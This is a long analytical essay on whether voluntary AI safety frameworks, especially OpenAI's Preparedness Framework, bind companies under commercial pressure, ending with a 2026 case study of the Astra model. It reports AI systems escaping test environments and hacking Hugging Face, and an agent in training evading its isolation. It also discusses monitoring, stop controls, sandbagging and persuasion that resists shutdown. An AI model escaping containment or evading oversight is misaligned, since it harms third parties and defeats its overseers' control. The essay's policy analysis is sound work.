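# Can voluntary AI safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, hold a company against commercial pressure?

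## What a safety framework is and what it would mean for one to bind

A safety framework is a document in which a company that builds advanced AI models states which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. These steps can include adding protections against misuse, delaying release or, in some frameworks, halting the model's development. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. Each company wrote its own framework, applies it to its own models and can rewrite it, while competing with the others to sell those models.

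### The parts of a framework

For example, Anthropic's safety policy in 2025 had a risk category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Within that category, Anthropic set a capability threshold, a described level of ability that triggers duties once a model reaches it. A model would reach this threshold if it could significantly help a person with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. The wording appears in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

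The next part of a framework is the tests. For its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran uplift trials, in which researchers compare novices who have the model's help with novices who don't. It also checked how much of the work of acquiring a pathogen the model could automate, and how well the model answered a public set of laboratory biology questions. A model that crosses the threshold needs stronger safeguards, in the form of tighter security around its weights (the file of numbers that a thief could run as a private copy) and limits on what users can get out of it. A framework also needs a procedure for deciding whether the tests show a crossing and whether the safeguards are good enough. The last part is a procedure for amending the others.

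The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this kind of rule an "if-then commitment". Companies commonly test a model before adding safeguards, then estimate the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

How tightly a framework binds a company depends a good deal on its wording. Two honest people could disagree about whether a model helps a novice "significantly". Microsoft deliberately chose verbal thresholds to stay flexible while the science is young, whereas xAI and Magic rely on benchmark scores. Scores leave less room for disagreement, but the company picks the benchmark, which may measure the wrong thing. The frameworks also differ in how firmly they commit the company to act. Meta wrote that it "will stop development" of a model that reaches its critical level if it cannot reduce the risk, while xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

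METR counted how many of twelve published policies contain each of nine elements:

| Element | Policies with it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Accountability (internal or external oversight) | 12 |
| Procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
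| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation of abilities in tests | 7 |

Elicitation means trying hard to bring out everything a model can do. A half-hearted test gives a low score, which never triggers the rule. Five of the twelve companies did not commit to elicitation. Every company kept a way to update its policy, but four set no conditions for halting development, and one of those four, Cohere, set none for halting deployment either.

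### From one company's policy to twelve

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example on 19 September of that year. Anthropic (2023) called it a "public commitment" and limited it to catastrophic risks, meaning devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. No rival had promised anything comparable. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic stressed that it was acting unilaterally. It said that perhaps the most notable feature of its policy was the commitment to pause scaling, or delay new models, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures.

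OpenAI published the Preparedness Framework in December 2023. By the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, Google DeepMind also had a policy, bringing the number of detailed policies to three, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Developers without a safety framework were to publish one before the next summit, in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The signatories also agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable" (quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). The commitments were voluntary, and there was already some reason to doubt that companies would keep them. At an earlier summit, at Bletchley in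 England, four developers had agreed to let a government institute test their models before release. Three had not provided that access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

Four more companies joined later, making twenty. By December 2025 twelve had published a framework. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices instead, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

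The largest developers have revised their frameworks since METR's comparison a year ago, partly because American and European legal deadlines were approaching. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks. It still judges that the frameworks have "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

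### What a delay costs

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the three months to September 2026, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter and almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its operating loss for the quarter was $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026).

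Investors cover OpenAI's losses, and they have become harder to persuade. In September OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, but interest fell short, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). At the start of December it was seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If losses continued at the third quarter's rate, $20 billion would cover less than six months, though this is only a rough guide because an operating loss is not quite the same as cash spent. In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing, which it now expects in the first half of 2027.

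Anthropic's financial position is more comfortable, but it is still under pressure. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, but quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from more than 140% to around 47% as it prepared to list at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. (The two companies have historically calculated revenue differently.) Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, considers Anthropic profitable and puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic would still have to make those payments during a pause.

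Model releases change these numbers quickly. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower quarter mainly to a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals': users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's Astra impressed people. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that OpenAI recovered as demand rose for its newer models and business products, and The Straits Times also cites aggressive price cuts. OpenAI's revenue rose by a little over $3 billion between quarters. New models can explain only part of that increase, so it is a generous estimate of the immediate sales a company might lose by holding back a competitive model for three months. The estimate leaves out customers who move to a rival and stay there. OpenAI most wants business customers. A source told Axios, in *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, that OpenAI's president,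 Greg Brockman, has been assembling a leadership team that he hopes will carry the company past Anthropic in that market.

Not all investors push for haste. The Axios article *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that some Anthropic investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to talk less about catastrophe, but another told the outlet that the company's warnings were credible. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which the law requires to balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. After the listing, its founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That gives the founders room to accept a loss for the sake of safety if they choose to.

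### When a framework binds

A framework binds on a given occasion if the company acts against its commercial interest and would not have done so without the framework. "Commercial interest" has to mean sales and funding over the next few quarters, because over a long enough period a disaster is bad for business too. The company's critics could then describe any halt as self-interest.

It is hard to show that a company acted because of its framework and would otherwise have acted differently. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ruled out a listing that year and told Fortune that, with everything happening on safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reported the remark, along with Altman's assurance that the company felt no pressure to list. Even if the delay was costly and the reason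 sincere, it would not be evidence that the Preparedness Framework binds, because that document governs models, not share sales. Given OpenAI's later trouble raising money, an outsider also cannot rule out that it would have waited anyway.

Frameworks can have an effect without binding in this full sense, so it helps to distinguish three strengths. The weakest kind of framework describes what the company would do anyway. For example, a developer would test a new model before release for ordinary commercial reasons, so a promise to test it changes little. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments that may show this pattern. Companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI-made content and worst on securing model weights, which is probably more expensive.

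A stronger framework requires staff to run certain tests, write up the results and submit them to someone for sign-off. The company may still release the model exactly as planned, but it now has a record, and employees have had a chance to object. Sometimes the procedure also leads to an awkward public statement. In 2025, several developers announced that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. The strongest frameworks change what the company does, so that it releases a model later, in a more restricted form, to fewer people or not at all.

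Engineers who know that a test is coming may build the safeguards months ahead, so that the test passes without incident. Outsiders will mostly miss this kind of success, because it looks the same as a framework that only describes what the company would have done anyway. Counting visible conflicts between frameworks and commercial plans therefore probably understates how much frameworks change what companies do.

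Five questions help to sort the cases:

1. **Was the trigger clear?** If reasonable people can read the same test results as above or below the threshold, a company under pressure can choose the convenient reading.
2. **Did someone have the authority and the information to apply it?** A safety team that can only advise, or that sees the results a day before launch, has little of either.
3. **Did the company bear a cost?** Lost sales, a later launch or a weaker product would count. A pause during which nothing was ready to ship would not.
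4. **Did the company leave the text alone when it became inconvenient?** A rule that the company softens shortly before it would have applied has not bound anyone.
5. **Could an outsider tell?** If all the evidence comes from the company, the other four answers rest on its word.

### Promises that their maker can amend

The fourth question concerns the basic weakness of a voluntary framework, which is that the company can drop a clause without anyone else's consent, as a firm bound by a contract cannot. The company will most want to drop a clause when that clause starts to cost it money.

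There are still decent reasons to allow amendments. Thresholds written in 2023 described models that nobody had yet built, and Anthropic said in the first version of its policy that the framework would "evolve over time". Its revisions have become more frequent. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the policy, five of them from 2026. Some revisions may correct mistakes and others may remove obstacles, and readers can't tell which from a version number.

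Several pressures can make a company more likely to keep such a promise. A company that breaks a published commitment may lose trust, if somebody notices and customers care. Researchers who took the promise seriously can protest or leave. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, and public calls to slow the race followed. But a resignation also leaves the company with one fewer internal critic. Law can add penalties. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, though each company still chooses most of the wording.

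The last influence on whether a framework binds is what rivals promise. A company that holds back alone loses business and may not make the world much safer, because a competitor can release a similar model without the same protections. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* treats this as a coordination problem that the companies themselves acknowledge. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too.

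## What OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires and where it leaves discretion

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) on 18 December 2023 and replaced it with the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), usually called version 2, on 15 April 2025. In a separate document on its legal duties, issued in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Version 2 covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

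### Which abilities count

OpenAI tracks an ability closely only if the risk from it meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: someone can describe a causal route from the ability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm reaches the scale in the definition.
4. Net new: nobody could bring the harm about at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
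5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people suffer it at once, or no feasible measure could put it right.

Three categories meet all five criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research, including research on the system itself. OpenAI put five other abilities into "Research Categories", which it studies without setting High or Critical thresholds. Examples are autonomous replication and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

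The second criterion excludes any danger that nobody can yet measure, however serious. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objects to defending only against harms that someone can describe in detail, because a very capable system may cause harm in a way its makers didn't list. The Research Categories partly address this objection. For example, if OpenAI finds sandbagging, it plans to work around it or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's capabilities.

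### The High and Critical thresholds

A model rated High makes an existing route to severe harm significantly worse, and a model rated Critical opens an unprecedented one. In cybersecurity, the Critical rating depends partly on zero-day exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws unknown to the software's makers.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full engineering or synthesis cycle by itself |
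| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Builds working zero-day exploits of every severity, without human intervention, for many critical systems that are hardened and in real use, or plans and executes new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving each OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

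OpenAI must secure a model rated High during development and put safeguards in place before releasing it, though the details differ by category. If the model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also add safeguards against misalignment, meaning harmful actions the model takes that nobody asked for, before using it internally on a large scale. For AI self-improvement, the only specific requirement at High is security.

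OpenAI must have safeguards during the development of a model at the Critical level, whether or not it plans to release it. In cybersecurity, OpenAI must also "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard", and the other two categories have almost the same rule. No such standard existed in April 2025, since the appendix on safeguards covers only the High level. A halt was therefore the default for the first model to reach Critical, which makes this rule the firmest instruction in the document.

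### From a test score to a decision

Testing starts with automated evaluations. For each one, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached High or Critical. Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get it to do. OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release this way, as well as AI agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the frontier.

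Staff then send a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders. SAG can find that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. A score above the indicative threshold does not by itself determine the finding, which also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were.

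If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the planned deployment could lead to severe harm, the safeguard against each, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can recommend deployment, request more evaluation, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. SAG commits to keeping its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

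OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, makes the decision. Leadership appoints SAG's members and chair, and can approve or reject SAG's advice. It can also decide without SAG, which has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them.

SAG also reviews proposed changes to the framework, and leadership decides whether to adopt them. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year. Employees may report suspected violations and ask for a summary of the test results and of SAG's recommendation. Leadership would therefore find it hard to hide a rejected recommendation from employees who ask, though OpenAI doesn't promise to tell the public about one.

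### What "specified" and "sufficiently minimize" leave open

Read literally, the halt ends once OpenAI has specified a Critical standard in writing, even if nobody has yet built the safeguards it describes. The separate duty to have safeguards during development partly closes that gap, because OpenAI could not honestly restart training with only a written standard. But OpenAI writes the standard itself and has not committed to publishing it or having an outsider check it. Version 2 also sets no minimum that the standard must meet.

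The scope of "further development" is also unclear. The term could cover one training run, all work on a given model, or work on any model built from the same base. Evaluations and safety training might or might not count.

The framework doesn't put a number on "sufficiently minimize", either for how much risk may remain or for how confident OpenAI must be. Suppose expert testers need 200 hours to trick a model into helping with a biological weapon. OpenAI would have to decide whether 200 hours is enough, because it undertakes to choose a way of measuring each safeguard and a level the safeguard must reach. But it makes that choice case by case. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis posted on a discussion forum, points out that sufficiently minimizing the risk would be the right standard for any dangerous ability at any level. The phrase therefore gives almost no guidance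 on what a particular ability requires.

The same analysis finds that OpenAI's proposed evidence on misalignment is weak. The company lists testing in realistic settings and the record of earlier deployments as possible evidence that a model behaves well. A model that took harmful actions only rarely could pass such tests and still do serious damage once deployed.

### What changed from 2023

Version 1 had four risk levels, from low to critical. Staff were to score each model before and after applying safeguards, then called "mitigations", and the second score determined what OpenAI could do with the model.

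| Subject | Version 1 (2023) | Version 2 (2025) | Effect on the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Only at "medium" or below after mitigations | High models need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Looser pass mark, better method |
| Further development | Only at "high" or below after mitigations | At Critical, a halt until OpenAI has specified standards, and safeguards during development | Mostly looser |
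| Critical in cybersecurity | Zero-day exploits "across all software projects" | Zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems | Tighter |
| Critical in biology and chemistry | Included enabling anyone to create a known threat | No longer includes this | Looser |
| Critical in AI research | Fully autonomous research was enough | Superhuman research or a fivefold speed-up | Looser |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework | Looser |
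| Misalignment | One sentence, for Critical models | Safeguards for internal use from High in cybersecurity | Tighter |
| Tests during training | Whenever effective computing power more than doubled | At a chosen checkpoint, if forecasts justify it | Looser |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the evaluations | Only if OpenAI thinks them warranted and feasible | Looser |
| Rivals' releases | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards | Looser |

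The rule on release is hard to classify. Under version 1, staff would rerun the capability tests with the model's safeguards switched on, so a model trained to refuse dangerous requests would score low even if a clever prompt could get round the refusals. Version 2 replaced this with a direct assessment of each safeguard, which the forum analysis describes as a clear improvement. Mowshowitz calls the new rule a "rather large retreat on the commitments", but adds that little changes in practice, because under both versions OpenAI adds safeguards and releases the model. Still, an outsider could have compared a score of "high" with version 1's limit of "medium", whereas version 2's "sufficiently" sets no comparable limit.

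Version 2 of the framework lets OpenAI halt development later and resume it sooner than version 1 did. In a worked scenario in version 1, published in 2023, staff forecast that a model will reach critical cyber risk within six months, and OpenAI stops training it until mitigations are in place. Under version 2, such a forecast triggers extra safeguards and "extreme caution", but OpenAI doesn't have to halt development until the model reaches Critical, and the halt lasts until OpenAI has specified the standards. Version 2 is stricter on paper in one respect, because it drops version 1's explicit exception for work that makes a model safer.

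The new wording on cyberattacks is stricter because it triggers the duty earlier. Any model that can break all software can also break many hardened systems, but the reverse isn't true, and nobody could test "all software projects". Mowshowitz saw the thresholds as essentially unchanged. He may be right about the practical effect, because a model can also qualify through new attack strategies, and OpenAI did not change that criterion. When OpenAI applied the threshold to its model Astra in *Path to Astra* (2026), it paraphrased "without human intervention" as "without a person guiding each step". A model can meet that test slightly more easily, which makes it stricter for the company.

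OpenAI has greatly raised its critical threshold for AI research since 2023. Under the 2023 version, a model was critical if it could, for example, find and confirm a doubling of computing efficiency without help, or copy itself out of OpenAI's systems despite the security in place at the time. The new threshold has a leading indicator, superhuman research ability, and a lagging indicator, which measures how much research speeds up. Mowshowitz calculates that about three model generations would pass before the lagging indicator was met, which he considers far too late to halt.

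OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removes persuasion from the framework and leaves it to the company's rules on model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning with its tools and its investigations of misuse. No finding about persuasion can now delay a release under the framework. The forum analysis accepts the removal, but Mowshowitz objects that a very persuasive model could talk people out of stopping it, so the harm might well be irremediable.

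According to the forum analysis, OpenAI ignored its 2023 commitment on audits, and the new wording is "weaker but more honest". If that allegation is true, the promise OpenAI gave up had not constrained it.

### The adjustment clause

Another developer might release a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that its own precautions would then reduce the world's total risk by less, because attackers could use the other model. Once it has "rigorously" confirmed such a release, it may change the safeguards it requires in that category, on three conditions:

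- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The clause makes some sense, because if a dangerous ability is already freely available, strict controls on one more copy burden customers heavily and protect few people. The public acknowledgement also matters, since it means OpenAI can't relax its safeguards quietly and must in effect accuse a rival that is named or can be guessed. Mowshowitz welcomes the acknowledgement but wants OpenAI to name the other company. He also suggests that a trusted third party compare the safeguards, because otherwise two companies could each claim that the other is reckless. As written, the clause lets OpenAI judge for itself whether it has met the conditions.

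Competition can also influence OpenAI's safeguards less visibly. When SAG assesses ordinary safeguards, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models and their known protections. None of the three conditions applies to that assessment, so SAG could find a weaker safeguard sufficient because a similar model is already on sale, without OpenAI ever invoking the clause. It is also unclear whether the clause could shorten a halt at Critical. The clause covers the level of safeguards, not halts, but lowering that level could shorten a halt because a lower standard is quicker to specify.

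### An imaginary model that may be Critical

Suppose OpenAI is partway through training a model called Larch, and its engineers suspect it is very good at breaking into computers. People would have to make choices at nine points.

1. Someone decides to test Larch before it is finished. OpenAI does this if its forecasts suggest severe risk before release, and SAG settles doubtful cases.
2. Testers pick the targets, say 30 hardened systems, and decide which tools Larch may use and for how long. They set the indicative threshold at ten successes.
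3. Larch breaks into eleven systems, but in two cases a researcher restarted a crashed tool. The staff writing the Capabilities Report decide whether that was human intervention.
4. SAG decides whether nine or eleven systems out of 30 are "many". It can order a deep dive instead, for which there is no deadline, and nothing in version 2 tells OpenAI to stop training in the meantime. If the members disagree, the chair decides.
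5. The chief executive accepts or rejects SAG's advice, or acts without it.
6. If there is a halt, managers decide what it covers: only the current training run, or also evaluations, safety training and a smaller model built from Larch.
7. Staff draft a Critical standard, and leadership decides how demanding it must be.
8. SAG judges whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. The chief executive then accepts the remaining risk or doesn't.
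9. The SSC decides whether to review any of this, and the board may reverse the result.

OpenAI could also amend the framework at any stage. Conscientious people could take Larch through all nine points and still halt it promptly, and a rigid rule with a badly chosen number could easily do worse. But commercial pressure could affect the outcome without an open breach of the framework. If a group decided that nine out of 30 isn't "many", it would leave only a technical judgement, and even its members might not know how much the launch date influenced them. That decision would be harder to question than a chief executive's rejection of SAG's finding, which leaves a record that employees can ask about.

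### Does the framework guarantee anything?

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) state their conclusion in the title of their paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They use a method from affordance theory, the study of which actions an object makes possible or difficult for its users. They classed clauses in version 2 of the framework by whether each one allows, encourages, discourages, requests, demands or refuses an action by OpenAI's leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). In these terms, a speed bump discourages fast driving, while a locked gate refuses entry. They also compared the risks OpenAI tracks with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of 24 kinds of risk drawn from the research literature.

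Researchers found that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requests evaluation of a small minority of the risks they considered and requires it for none. They also concluded that the framework encourages the release of models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm, and that it allows the chief executive to release more dangerous models, especially if rivals have done so.

The evidence for the last finding is good. Leadership appoints SAG, controls the resources for the work, may reject SAG's recommendations and may act without SAG. The 2023 framework already stated all of these powers except the control of resources. Coggins and colleagues add that the chief executive, Sam Altman, co-leads the SSC, but they rely on the committee's 2024 founding announcement, and Altman left the committee that September.

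Their other findings are weaker. The framework's narrow coverage is partly deliberate because, as the researchers acknowledge, OpenAI handles problems such as bias and false statements elsewhere. The phrase "Medium capabilities for severe harm" sounds worse than its definition. In version 1, a model posed medium biological risk if it gave useful help to people who were already experts. Version 2 dropped the word "medium", and both versions allowed OpenAI to release such models.

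The method also has a problem. Coggins and colleagues say they found no demands in the framework partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". That is true of every written policy, including strict ones, so the absence of demands does little to distinguish OpenAI's text from a better one. They even class the board's power to reverse a decision as a request. Scoring several companies' frameworks to see which were firmer would have been more informative. The researchers list as limitations that they studied only one framework and did not systematically examine the regulations around it. California's SB 53, which requires OpenAI to follow its published framework, took effect after the paper appeared.

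OpenAI argues that it needs flexibility because the science is young and models change quickly. In 2023 it called its own thresholds "speculative". In 2025 it said many of the techniques in its appendix needed further research, and it now updates models so often that it relies on automated tests between slower, deeper ones. These are good reasons not to fix particular safeguards in advance, since a company bound to the best method of 2023 would have had to keep running tests that a clever prompt could defeat.

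Scientific uncertainty is a poorer reason for leaving the acceptable level of risk open, or for letting one person accept it. OpenAI could promise to publish any rejection of SAG's advice, or require the board's consent before development resumes at Critical, without predicting anything about future technology. Coggins and colleagues are therefore right that the text guarantees little, and scientific uncertainty only partly explains why. Their method cannot show whether OpenAI acts on the text in practice.

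### The promised rewrite

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, when it had preliminary evidence that Astra might be at Critical, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the rewrite was under way, but version 2 was still in place two weeks later, when OpenAI declared that Astra had reached Critical.

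By early December 2026 OpenAI had announced no new version of the Preparedness Framework. On 28 September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The company added that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices".

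OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, gives the fullest indication of what a rewrite might contain. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), in the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, a model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold release.

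OpenAI's newer safeguards fill a gap in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, whose checks mostly come before release. During research, OpenAI now trains frontier models without internet access and monitors everything they produce. A model must then pass tests of its alignment and of how easily people can monitor it before employees can use it in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code. Third parties also test the most capable models before public release.

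The reviews still depend on OpenAI's judgement of what evidence is enough. SAG may check the decision at each stage, and the SSC oversees the process, so the chain of authority seems largely unchanged. The company has also built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but someone has to give the order. On 20 September, before OpenAI announced that control, an AI agent in training got round its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and that a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the work, then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

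## August 2026: OpenAI pauses work on Astra after a critical cyber assessment

Astra, which OpenAI sells as GPT-6 Astra, was the first model the company rated Critical. The four weeks before its release were therefore the first test of OpenAI's promise to halt development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI publicly announced that it had stopped some of its work. But it never stopped all work on Astra, and part of the stoppage followed a July accident involving other models.

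### From the July incident to the release

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software, without the safeguards it uses in its public products. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and the other was unreleased, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). At the time OpenAI mainly monitored the models its staff used at work and its frontier reinforcement learning (RL) runs, which it considered the riskiest activities. It did not monitor every test in which a model could use tools, a gap the incident exposed. California later sued OpenAI over the incident.

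OpenAI immediately paused all work on its research computers in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused RL training of its latest models intended for release, including Astra, for two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told the Black Hat security conference in the first week of August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI had not yet reached any conclusion about Astra's rating when he spoke.

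On the night of Thursday 6 August, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls, began monitoring Astra wherever the model could act by itself, and promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* correctly explained that this was a preliminary assessment and not a rating. Other outlets blurred the difference, including The Rundown, whose *OpenAI puts the safety brakes on Astra* reported that OpenAI had already "designated" the model critical.

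On 18 August OpenAI said the two-week training pause was over, but a significant number of Astra and cyber-related jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and the company's largest planned RL run was on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September it formally rated Astra Critical and, in the same post, said its safeguards were good enough for release.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the finding, first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for cyber defenders. Paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI charged developers $10 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $50 per million output tokens. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, noted that Anthropic charged the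 same for its competing Claude Fable models.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI's most eye-catching result was Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on tests and safeguards that OpenAI published with the model, describes the method. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable source code, the patch that fixed it and a short description of the bug, and has to build a working attack. The test has 16 markers of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. A model that reaches the last marker on any of five attempts gets full marks for that flaw. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried.

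OpenAI warned that the score may be inflated, because Astra could have read about old flaws during training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given. It then recalled a different V8 flaw, published later, and used it to complete the attack. Even without inflation, a score of 100% would be weak evidence for a Critical rating, which depends on finding flaws that nobody has described.

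To avoid the contamination problem, OpenAI built a newer set of 20 severe V8 flaws, all made public after Astra's training data ended. Astra took full control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while writing much less. It also found two zero-day flaws and used them in its attacks, which it couldn't have done by recalling its training data. OpenAI began reporting both to the software's maintainers.

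The expert-led assessments come closest to the wording of the threshold. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used product and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts could check its results and step in for safety, but they could not offer ideas or steer it away from dead ends. Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser and run code outside the browser's protective sandbox. The experts then realised that this version of the browser lacked some of the defences that ordinary users have, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release. It succeeded after another 12 hours. In a hardened operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

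Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, gave Astra 226 challenges in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included finding new flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

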